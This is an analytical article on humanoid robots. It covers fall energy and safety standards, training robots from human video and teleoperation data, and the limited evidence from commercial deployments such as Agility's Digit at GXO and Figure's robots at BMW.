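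Digit 5 has sensors and software designed to detect people nearby, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. According to Black, the robot puts down its load and squats into a seated position when its software can't interpret a safety situation. A seated robot can't fall far, so cutting its power is much less dangerous. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) also describes a pendant from the safety company FORT Robotics that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately. To keep a biped upright, that command also has to trigger a controlled stop.

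All these measures work only if the robot has working motors, a charged battery and enough balance to finish the movement. In tests of X2-N, a laboratory prototype, the robot changed from wheels to feet under its own weight, and three of 30 attempts failed because it either fell or left a marked square. Across all the tests, the causes of failure included loose screws, overheated joints and a weak battery. A commercial robot should do better, but any of these faults could also happen during an emergency stop.

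Sitting down also takes time. Designers of machine guards commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot needed two seconds to put down a tote and squat, it would have to detect that person more than three metres away.

### The energy in a fall

A falling robot releases potential energy equal to its mass times g times the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 65-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, that is

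**65 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 450 joules**

which is about the energy of a 10-kilogram sack dropped from 4.6 metres. The example is realistic, since Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If it toppled stiffly, like a felled tree, its head would hit the floor at about seven metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A robot that folds up as it falls would land more gently.

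Brooks warns against judging full-size robots by small ones that feel safe to stand beside. Doubling every length multiplies mass by eight, and he reasons that the energy a robot puts into its movements to keep its balance also rises eightfold. The energy released in a fall rises sixteenfold, because the robot has eight times the mass and its centre of mass drops twice as far. In general, scaling every length by a factor s multiplies fall energy by s⁴.

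A half-size copy of the 65-kilogram robot would weigh about eight kilograms and release only 28 joules in a fall. Most small humanoids on sale are larger than that, but a robot 1.3 metres tall, 80% of the average height, would still release only about 40% as much energy. The rule also predicts a weight of about 33 kilograms at that height, close to X2-N's actual 30.7.

The motors can add to the danger. When a walking robot recovers from a stumble, its legs push against the ground and absorb the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs may swing through the air at high speed and hit whatever is in the way. Most humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Prather and Keller found only two exceptions, 1X and Clone.

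How badly a person is hurt depends on where and how the robot lands. If a tenth of the 450 joules goes into someone's body over a distance of two centimetres, the average force is 2,250 newtons. The contact limits for robot arms that work beside people are a few hundred newtons at most.

Limiting a robot's speed does little to reduce the energy of a fall. According to Beijing Daily, the Chinese standards recommend that humanoids move no faster than 0.5 metres a second near people. At that speed, the 65-kilogram robot has only eight joules of energy from its forward motion, but a fall would still release about 450.

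Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and writes that he was once much too close to a Digit when it fell. The distance is a rule of thumb, but it is reasonable for a machine 1.6 metres tall with moving limbs.

The commenter who appears to work for Agility replied under the essay that older Digit robots stored energy in fibreglass springs, and that newer ones imitate springs through motor control. The commenter did not dispute the three-metre advice, defended separate work areas, and added that safety standards are being extended to humanoids.

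Those work areas take up space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't put 150 robots behind plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20, presumably in feet. The enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres. At a rent of $10 a square foot a year, each would cost $2,000 a year, or 50 cents an hour over two shifts. Losing the work that the robot could do outside its enclosure would be a greater loss. Replacing the walls with a rule that people stay three metres away would take more space around a stationary robot, because a circle of that radius covers about 300 square feet, compared with 200 for the enclosure.

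### Rules for robots that can fall

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Prather and Keller say that it and related standards rest on an unstated assumption that a robot has a fixed or stable base. The American standard R15.08-1 is the only one they found that doesn't exclude legged robots, but it covers tipping only when caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out. The existing standard for personal care robots includes stability tests borrowed from wheelchairs.

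The International Organization for Standardization is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, according to ISO, so it was still several stages from publication. The draft covers legged robots and wheeled ones that balance actively. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it excludes homes. A planned second part will cover how to install these robots safely.

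Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1 and a related American technical report. The company has useful experience, but also an interest in rules that its own robot can meet. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe. The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the existing directive in early 2027. Makers who want to sell there will have to comply with the regulation even if the ISO standard is not ready.

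China is writing standards faster. Its first six mostly set minimum performance levels, such as a stable walking speed of at least one metre a second without a load. A draft plan from the industry ministry calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

The hardest thing to standardise is proof that a robot will keep its balance. For a typical safety function on an industrial robot, such as an emergency stop, engineers have to show less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which they can estimate from the failure rates of the parts. But a wet patch or an unexpected push can make a biped fall even when every part is working. Prather and Keller therefore argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, and they found no standard test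 for balance. They recommend developing common tests before using them to set safety limits. Frey and colleagues add that engineers still can't give formal guarantees for much of what learned walking controllers can do.

Field experience is still too limited to show how rare dangerous falls are. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal. The usual statistical rule is that if an event hasn't happened in N hours, its true rate could still be as high as 3/N per hour. Even 65,000 hours without a dangerous fall would therefore be compatible with one every 22,000 hours, or every five and a half years for a robot on two shifts. Showing a rate below one in a million hours would take three million hours without such a fall, which a fleet of 1,000 robots on two shifts could complete in about nine months.

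### Working without a fence

No full-size walking humanoid is publicly known to be certified for unfenced work beside people. Every Digit that Agility has deployed works behind barriers. Agility plans to deliver Digit 5, which is meant to be the first to work without them, in the first half of 2027. If it does, it will beat the 24-month timetable in the reply to Brooks.

Digit 5 will have what Agility calls cooperative safety, meaning it can share a space with people at a safe distance. That could be enough for a warehouse aisle, but not for helping someone out of bed. Interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes a robot that recognises an approaching person and powers off parts of itself. If people pass often, those stops will reduce the robot's output, but Agility has not published figures on how much.

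Humanoids aren't banned for lacking a certificate, because ISO standards are voluntary. They already mix with crowds at shows and demonstrations. Agility says companies whose robots bump into people there have not made safety a priority, though it competes with some of them. Wheeled humanoids whose base is stable without power have an easier route to unfenced work, because existing standards already cover much of the risk. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

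Public records of injuries are scarce, and Brooks's account of the falling Digit describes a near miss. The scarcity of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety, because barriers have kept most working humanoids away from people. In the best-known lawsuit, filed in November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, alleged that the company had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

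## Whether human shape makes a robot easier to teach

Makers accept the expense and danger of a humanlike body partly because they expect it to ease their shortage of training data. Billions of people cook, pack and tidy every day. If a robot has a person's reach and joints, and a camera at eye level, a recording of someone doing a job is nearly a recording of the robot doing it. Figure called this a "unique structural advantage" of humanoids when it announced its video programme, *Project Go-Big*, in September 2025.

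How much a human shape helps in teaching a robot depends on how much the robot can learn from watching people and how much of a human body it needs to do so.

### From a person's hands to a robot's motors

The most direct way to teach a robot is teleoperation, in which a person controls it remotely while a computer records data from its cameras and joints. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, says the operator usually moves a second copy of the robot or wears a virtual-reality headset, and repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. The recordings fit the robot exactly because they came from it, but collecting them is tedious.

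First-person video is easier to collect, because people only have to wear a camera while they work. But the video shows hands, and a robot needs joint angles. With ordinary cameras, software has to estimate the movements afterwards. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead used Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every finger joint, to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces.

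*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Nvidia, trained a model on hand movements from 20,854 hours of video recorded in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimates how the head camera moved and finds 21 points on each hand. If W₀ is the wrist's position and angle at the start of a short movement, and Wₜ is its position and angle a moment later, the model learns the change between them, W₀⁻¹Wₜ, which doesn't depend on where the person was standing. For the fingers, a program finds the angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match the 21 points without bending any joint too far, a step called retargeting.

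The researchers then trained a vision-language-action model, the same kind as RT-2, to predict the next short stretch of movement. They adapted it using about 50 hours of footage of people and four hours of a teleoperated robot doing the same kinds of tabletop task, filmed from matching angles. They then gave it 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The model therefore still needed robot data, although the human video reduced the amount required.

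The test tasks were hard: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, using tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. To isolate the effect of the video, the team left out the matched recordings and varied only the number of hours. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The model's error in predicting hand movements fell along a nearly perfect curve:

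**L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)**

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 with each doubling of the data. The curve would still reach zero at about three million hours, so it has to flatten before that.

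*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) later found the same trend when it varied the amount of human video from none to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed. The success rate rose with each increase in video. The experiment covered four tasks with 20 trials of each, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Figure and Tesla bet on video

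Tesla moved its Optimus training towards video in 2025. According to press reports that Brooks cites, it had relied on teleoperation and motion-capture suits, then switched to having workers film themselves folding T-shirts and picking things up while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras.

Figure first partnered with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes. Figure reported that its robots had learned to find their way through cluttered rooms from human video alone. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Figure's current dataset, Index, adding about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, about 2,100 people are recording at any given moment, and each contributor records for just under four hours a week on average, so the two numbers are at least consistent.

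In September 2026 Figure tested the result, a model called Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, compared with 9% for the same system without Index, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Fox gives 8% rather than 9%.

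A score of 56% for whole chores can reflect much higher reliability on each step. A robot that tidies 14 toys and handles each one correctly 96% of the time will finish the room without a mistake in 56% of attempts. That score is still far below what a household would accept, and the robot is slow. In Figure's videos, it took about a minute and a half to tidy a room but more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

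The jump from 9% also overstates what human video adds to normal practice. The weaker system started from random settings, but developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the web, as Figure did with its previous model, Helix 02. Helix 02 is therefore a fairer baseline. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much task-specific data, even though Helix 2.5 was working in unfamiliar homes and Helix 02 had trained at the site where it worked.

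Only the homes and objects were unfamiliar, since Figure had trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere. Others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That claim is too strong if the 30 homes were as new to the robots as Figure says. But the test shows only that the robots can do known chores in new places, not that they can learn any chore a person can do.

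### What video leaves out

Brooks thinks this approach will fail because a camera can't record touch or force. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also measure how hard the muscles are pulling.

Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed with anaesthetic, and she takes about four times as long, fumbling repeatedly and dropping a match she can't pick up again. She does eventually light one, so sight and the feeling in the rest of her hand can partly make up for the loss.

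Brooks also argues that computers learned to recognise speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture, store and replay sounds and pictures in a form that suits human senses. Nobody has done that for touch, so developers don't yet know what to record.

Better training data won't make robot hands stronger or more durable. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers with the strength, toughness and working life that industry needs, which is why simple two-fingered grippers are still standard. Roland Berger's finding that advanced hands wear out within a year supports this.

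Makers have started to add the missing senses. Figure 03 has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that uses both, along with the head cameras and joint readings. But ordinary video of people has no touch readings, so a robot has to learn how to use touch from the much smaller amount of data that robots collect.

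Other groups are changing how they record people. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, whose touch sensors record each contact. The wearer feels some of the force at the joints, but the glove does not reproduce touch on the skin. Brooks considers the device a step forward but a long way from capturing everything a hand feels.

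The start-up Generalist uses wearable pincers it calls "data hands", according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Generalist argues that people work faster and more fluidly with the pincers than by teleoperation, which gives them no sense of force.

Experiments since Brooks's essay suggest that he was partly wrong. The robot in *EgoScale* used cameras and joint readings, and its makers mention no touch sensors. It could still unscrew caps and separate cards, which people do largely by feel. But it was unreliable. In a harder test with one robot demonstration per bottle, it scored 0.55 out of 1 on water bottles, and a typical failure was losing its grip once the cap was off.

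Figure's test is less informative about Brooks's objection, because its chores need little sense of touch. Holson had already noted that a robot can fold towels by pinching and pulling, can check its grip by sight, and needs to be accurate only to within one to three centimetres. A better test would be finding one shirt by feel in a packed gym bag, an example from Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*.

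### The 100,000-year data gap

Even if recordings capture the right things, there may be too few of them. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data. He writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that, at current rates, a general-purpose robot trained on a comparable amount of data would arrive in 100,000 years.

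The first number is about right. Meta trained one of its language models on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86,000 years to read them.

Goldberg argues that neither online video nor simulation can supply the data needed to train a robot's hands. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture. Simulation works well for walking and even backflips but badly for hands, because grip depends on friction and small deformations that nobody can model accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can mean a dropped glass. That leaves teleoperation, where eight hours of work gives eight hours of data, as Goldberg put it in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

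The weak step is "at current rates". If developers collect one year of data in the first year and multiply the amount by g every year, the total after n years is

**(gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)**

The total passes 100,000 years in year 17 if it doubles every year, or in year six if it grows tenfold every year. Goldberg's figure is a good measure of how far behind robotics was in 2025, but it doesn't reliably predict when the field will catch up.

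Data collection has grown very quickly. In November 2025, three months after Goldberg's article, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data (about 31 years), with 10,000 hours being added each week, or 59 years of data per year. By April 2026, Generalist had more than half a million hours. Figure's Index is growing by about 2,100 years of data per year. At that pace, it would take 48 years to reach 100,000 years of data, or less than six if the pace doubled annually.

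Goldberg could object, as Roland Berger does, that most of this data comes from people and so lacks the robot's motor commands. The objection matters less if human recordings can replace most robot data, as *EgoScale* and Figure's test suggest. Paying people $30 an hour to teleoperate robots for 100,000 years of data would cost about $26 billion, not counting the robots, so companies have a strong reason to find a substitute.

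Robots may also need less data than language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as the biggest language models were trained on. Scientific American uses this to show how far behind robots are, but the child collected that data in only four years, so a system that learned as efficiently as a child would not need 100,000 years. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of its data mattered more than the volume.

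Generalist trained its GEN-1 model, from April 2026, on about 57 years of data. With about an hour of robot data for each task, the model reached 99% success on simple tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. The previous model averaged 64%, and systems without that training averaged 19%. Some of the improvement came from better training methods, and Generalist says other tasks fall short of 99%.

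New tasks are harder. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that the company's next model succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and zips, after a single demonstration of three to 12 seconds. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. Generalist sells these models and ran the tests itself, but its results point in the same direction as those from Nvidia and Figure.

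### Earning first

Goldberg proposes instead to build specialized machines that customers will pay for now, and to have the machines collect data as they work. In the method he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", engineers split a job into parts such as locating an object, planning a path and controlling the motors, then test and repair each part separately. They add learned models where these help.

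His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data, which Ambi used to improve them and to teach a related skill, stacking.

That is only five or six years of data per year, far less than Generalist collects, but customers pay for the work that produces it. The data also comes from real robots and includes their mistakes. The drawback is that the task hardly changes, even though the packages vary. Sorting has led to stacking, but stacking is still very different from making beds.

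The plan also weakens the argument that a human shape makes a robot easier to teach. If specialized robots collect most of the data, a humanoid can benefit from it only if skills transfer easily between different kinds of body. In that case, robots of other shapes can learn from people too.

### How much of the advantage needs a human shape

The best evidence on this comes from robots without human hands. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at the start-up Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech treated people as another type of robot. Their robots had two arms with simple grippers, and some had a mobile base. The researchers filmed people for three to five hours per task with cameras worn on the head and wrists. They tracked each hand's path but didn't try to infer when a gripper should close, which the model learned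 from robot data alone.

The human recordings helped on all four tasks. People had filmed themselves doing the work in an apartment new to the robot. With those recordings, the robot's success at tidying a spice rack there rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table of new objects rose from 53% to 63%. The robots had handled eggs but had never sorted them by colour, and their sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%.

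Recordings of people helped only models that had already trained on a wide variety of robot tasks and settings, and they helped more when that training included other types of robot. On the table-clearing task, the recordings helped in much the same way as data from a different model of robot arm, but neither was as good as data from the robot itself.

Data from other robots can be valuable too. Physical Intelligence found that one of its household models succeeded at 83% of familiar kinds of task, but only 67% when trained without data from other robot bodies. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a single model that controls both full humanoids and other two-armed robots, with either hands or grippers. A smaller version can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data. In *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), Dream Labs says its model can control new two-armed gripper robots without any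 data from them. The company sells access to the model, and a pair of suitable arms can cost as little as $2,000.

Human recordings have helped robots with very different bodies:

| Source | Robot | Recordings of people | Change in result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Wheeled humanoid with its base and torso fixed, 22-joint hands | 1,000 hours, then 20,000 | Score of 0.30 to 0.71 |
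| Kareer and colleagues | Two arms with grippers | 3 hours for the spice rack | 32% to 71% |
| Nvidia, GR00T N1.5 | GR-1 humanoid | Videos that include the new objects | 15% to 55% |
| Figure, Helix 2.5 | Legged humanoid | Index | 9% to 56% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the robot bodies from the table, but it does show that a robot doesn't need legs, or even fingers, to learn from people.

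Fingers still matter for some work. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on wrist movements alone, it did badly at all their tasks, especially those with tongs and cards, and often gripped too weakly or closed the hand too soon. But a robot's hand doesn't have to match a human's exactly. Training on human video also raised the success rate of a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands by more than 30 percentage points.

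Human video helps least with training a robot's legs. The G1 in that study used a separate program for balance and walking, and Figure trained Helix 02's balance controller entirely in simulation. Recordings of people can make a robot's gait more natural and easier to train, as Frey and colleagues note, but a wheeled robot has no gait to learn. Figure also argues that homes are too cramped for a wheeled base, but that argument doesn't depend on whether the robot learns from people.

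Wearable and hand-held grippers reduce the advantage of humanlike hands by making the person's hand work like the robot's, so the robot can have a cheap, tough gripper. But the person has to wear or hold the device, and can't use its pincers for tasks such as tying shoelaces. A robot with humanlike hands can learn from anyone wearing a head-mounted camera, including people doing their jobs, and from tasks that need all five fingers. The claim that human shape makes a robot easier to teach holds up best here, though it depends on someone building robot fingers that last.

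A wheeled humanoid with good hands and a camera at head height could learn from nearly all the same recordings as a legged one. To show that legs help a robot learn, a company would have to train a legged robot, a wheeled one and a pair of gripper arms on the same human data and test them on the same chores. Figure's 30-home test did not compare its humanoid with any other robot.

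## What humanoids have done on the job so far

Figure both ran its home test and published the results, as most makers of humanoids do. Work in a factory or warehouse can provide better evidence, because the customer may contradict the maker and has to decide whether to keep paying.

In a staged demonstration, the maker picks the task and the setting, and there is no customer. In a pilot, the robot works at a customer's site, but the customer may pay little and has made no commitment. In a paid service, a customer has signed a contract for the robot's work, though it may be paying only for an experiment. A repeat order is the most convincing evidence, because the buyer already knows the robot's faults.

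| Robot | Site | Job | Best evidence so far | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | GXO, Georgia | Moving totes from mobile robots to a conveyor | Repeat order | Customer and maker |
| Digit | Schaeffler, United States | Handling parts | Paid service | Customer and maker, with different robot counts |
| Digit | Toyota, Canada | Handling parts | Paid service after a pilot | Maker and press |
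| Apollo | GXO tests | Collecting kits of items, and other tasks | Pilot, with a conditional plan for up to 1,000 robots | Customer and maker |
| Figure's robots | BMW, South Carolina | Moving parts from containers to trolleys | Pilot | Customer and maker |
| Aeon | BMW | Carrying spoilers between lines | Pilot | Maker |
| Optimus | Tesla | Basic factory tasks | In-house trials | Maker, which is also the customer |
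| Atlas | Hyundai | Sorting parts for assembly workers | Plan | Parent company of the maker |

### 100,000 totes in Georgia

Agility's Digit has the longest public record. GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies, began a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year robots-as-a-service contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that serves the clothing brand Spanx, Digit lifts totes off mobile robots and sets them on a conveyor. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites slides Agility published in October, which list three robots at GXO and an accuracy of about 98% "while on-task".

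Agility first reported the figure of more than 100,000 totes, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics' Digit humanoid passes 100,000-tote milestone in live GXO implementation*. GXO has since repeated the figure, so it no longer depends on Agility's word.

Digit had moved 100,000 totes by November 2025, a small number for the time it took. TMTPost's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) gives an average of 196 totes a day for the whole site over the roughly 510 days since the launch. At 45 totes an hour, the rate Live in the Future assumed for a person, one worker would move that many in under four and a half hours. If three robots shared the work, each moved about 65 totes a day. At 98% accuracy, about four totes a day would go wrong across the site.

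The total doesn't prove that Digit is slow, because the robots may have spent much of the day waiting for totes, or GXO may have run them for only a few hours. Outsiders can't tell, because nobody publishes totes per robot per hour, hours per robot, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person's help, as Nexithon Technologies points out. In October 2026, GXO also repeated the "more than 100,000" that Agility had announced 11 months earlier, although at the old pace the total would have passed 160,000 by then.

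A robot on subscription costs the same when it is idle. At the price Agility plans to charge for Digit 5, three robots would cost $306,000 a year, or more than $4 for each of the roughly 71,000 totes a year that the site averaged. A worker who costs $30 an hour and moves 45 totes an hour costs 67 cents a tote. GXO's actual price is not public, so the $4 figure only illustrates how low use raises the cost per tote.

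### What the customer says

On GXO's August 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked chief executive Patrick Kelleher how many of the company's robots would be humanoids. "In production, zero will be humanoids this year," Kelleher replied. GXO had run 45 humanoid pilots and had not yet made a return on any. Kelleher thought a return was a couple of years away, and production use probably two. GXO expects to have about 20,000 robots of all kinds across its network this year, according to FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO's fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M*.

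The customer in the industry's best-known commercial deployment seems to consider it an experiment. The same three robots can be called a "paid service" or a "pilot", depending on who is describing them.

Less than three months later, GXO ordered more Digits. It will put them in warehouses in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, from early 2027, starting with the current Digit 4, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). In *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Kelleher now spoke of "measurable value", and takes the order as proof that the robots in Georgia are doing a fantastic job. TMTPost argues, more plausibly, that GXO is paying to learn early so that it has the site data and safety procedures ready when the robots improve. That explanation fits both of Kelleher's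 statements.

GXO is also hedging by working with several robot makers. It has service contracts with Agility and Reflex Robotics, and in November it signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years. The first would arrive on subscription in late 2027, but only if Apollo meets agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). In tests of warehouse tasks such as collecting items into kits, Apollo worked at 96% of the human benchmark.

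That is the best speed anyone has reported for a humanoid in this kind of work, and if the robot sustained it for a full shift, there would be little doubt about its output. But the two companies evaluated more than 50 tasks at Apptronik's own test centre, and a good result there is little evidence of how the robot would perform in a busy warehouse in December. A conditional letter of intent is also weaker evidence than GXO's modest order for more Digits.

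### 65,000 hours and very little revenue

Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, but its merger filing lists $1.8 million in revenue for 2025 (Crowe). Nexithon Technologies notes that Agility calls the sites "committed" facilities, so some may not have working robots yet.

Agility's revenue fell in 2026. The company took in $174,362 in the first six months and sold no robots. At the planned Digit 5 subscription price, that amount would pay for between three and four robots. According to TMTPost, about 63.5% of 2025 revenue came from related parties (shareholders or others with close ties to the company), leaving roughly $650,000 from everyone else.

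The hours look less impressive when divided across the fleet. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), a market-research page, guesses that about 75 Digits exist, with a range of 40 to 150. If there are 75, each would have worked about 870 hours on average, or around five months of single shifts. TMTPost, using different guesses, estimates 720 to 2,400 hours per robot per year, or 8% to 27% of all the hours in a year. The long-running Sawyer robot that Brooks described alone worked more than half as many hours as all the Digits combined.

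Agility's other customers have taken only a few robots each. Schaeffler, a German car-parts company that also makes actuators for humanoids, has said twice that three Digits work in its American plants, but Agility's slides show eight. New Market Pitch reports that the robots have worked eight-hour daily shifts at Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm signed a service contract after a pilot. It had contracted for seven robots, and by April 2026 Agility was deploying three of them. Mercado Libre, the Latin American online retailer, has a commercial agreement for a site in Texas. The tractor maker AGCO plans a pilot in 2027, and three manufacturers that Agility doesn't name are paying it to develop applications.

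Amazon tested Digit over several years and invested in Agility, but it no longer appears among Agility's active customers. Agility told GeekWire that it had "completed multiple pilots" with Amazon and looked forward to working with it again once the next robot was out. That may happen, but Amazon, which knows as much about warehouse robots as any buyer, has so far not moved from pilots to a paid service.

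The $300 million order for Digit 5 is hard to place on this scale. The customer is a related party. According to TMTPost, the contract releases robots in batches, and each batch depends on Digit 5 learning a particular use and meeting a throughput target that the two sides have yet to agree on. The customer's warrants cover 453 Agility shares for each robot it orders. These terms are a sensible way to share the risk of an unproven machine, but they also mean that the largest order in the American industry depends mostly on what Digit will be able to do later.

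### Humanoids in car plants

The clearest independent assessment of a humanoid's speed comes from BMW, which is trying Figure's robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot takes parts out of containers, puts them in a trolley and pulls the trolley away. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, as telling the New York Times that such robots are "still slower than humans", though improving fast.

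In an earlier job at the same plant, Figure's previous model loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. In November 2025 the company reported that the model had worked 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to over 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour, enough for about 24 cars. This was a useful amount of real production work, but loading a fixture with the same few parts is one of the oldest jobs for industrial arms.

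Hexagon, a Swedish measurement-technology company, also has its Aeon robot at BMW. Aeon picks up a spoiler at one line and carries it about 30 metres to another. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Arnaud Robert, who runs Hexagon's robotics business, describes this job and a plan that could put up to 1,000 Aeons in Schaeffler's factories (Koetsier, 2026). He says Hexagon most closely tracks cycle time and how often a person has to step in. These are the right measures, and customers would learn a lot if makers published them.

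Tesla and Hyundai are harder to judge because they would be buying robots from themselves. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla was not yet using Optimus in its factories in any material way. Tesla has since stopped building two car models in part of its California factory to make room for Optimus production, which is strong evidence of Musk's confidence but doesn't show how much work the robot can do. Hyundai plans to have Atlas, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, sort parts for assembly workers, starting at its Georgia plant in 2028 under the schedule it announced in January. An order from a rival carmaker would be stronger evidence that the robots are useful than an order from Hyundai, which has its own reasons to want them to succeed.

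### Who buys the robots in China

China ships nearly all the world's humanoids, but these robots can end up in laboratories or on stage. HSBC's Helen Fang, whose work draws on supplier visits, estimates that factories account for about half of Chinese demand in 2026, government and private programmes for 30%, and exhibitions and demonstrations for 20%, according to Nexithon Technologies.

If that is right, it is a large change from 2025. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids went into use worldwide that year but only a few thousand were doing jobs. He said buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Unitree earned nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from research and education, according to its prospectus. Some of UBTech's biggest orders came from data-collection centres, where people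 operate the robots by remote control to record training data.

Chinese customers took roughly 19,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count, so Fang's estimate of half would put nearly 10,000 in factories. Published production results cover only a tiny fraction of that number. Factories can also buy humanoids to train them, test them or show them to visitors. Some are responding to policy, as China's industry ministry and its regulator of state-owned companies want the country to be able to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 by the end of the year.

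Some results are encouraging. Nexithon Technologies describes a trial in which PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. These figures are consistent, since 2,283 tasks in eight hours is one every 12.6 seconds. But a single shift is a short test. By the same rule of thumb that applies to falls, one error-free shift is compatible with a true rate of up to three errors a shift, and each error could stop a line.

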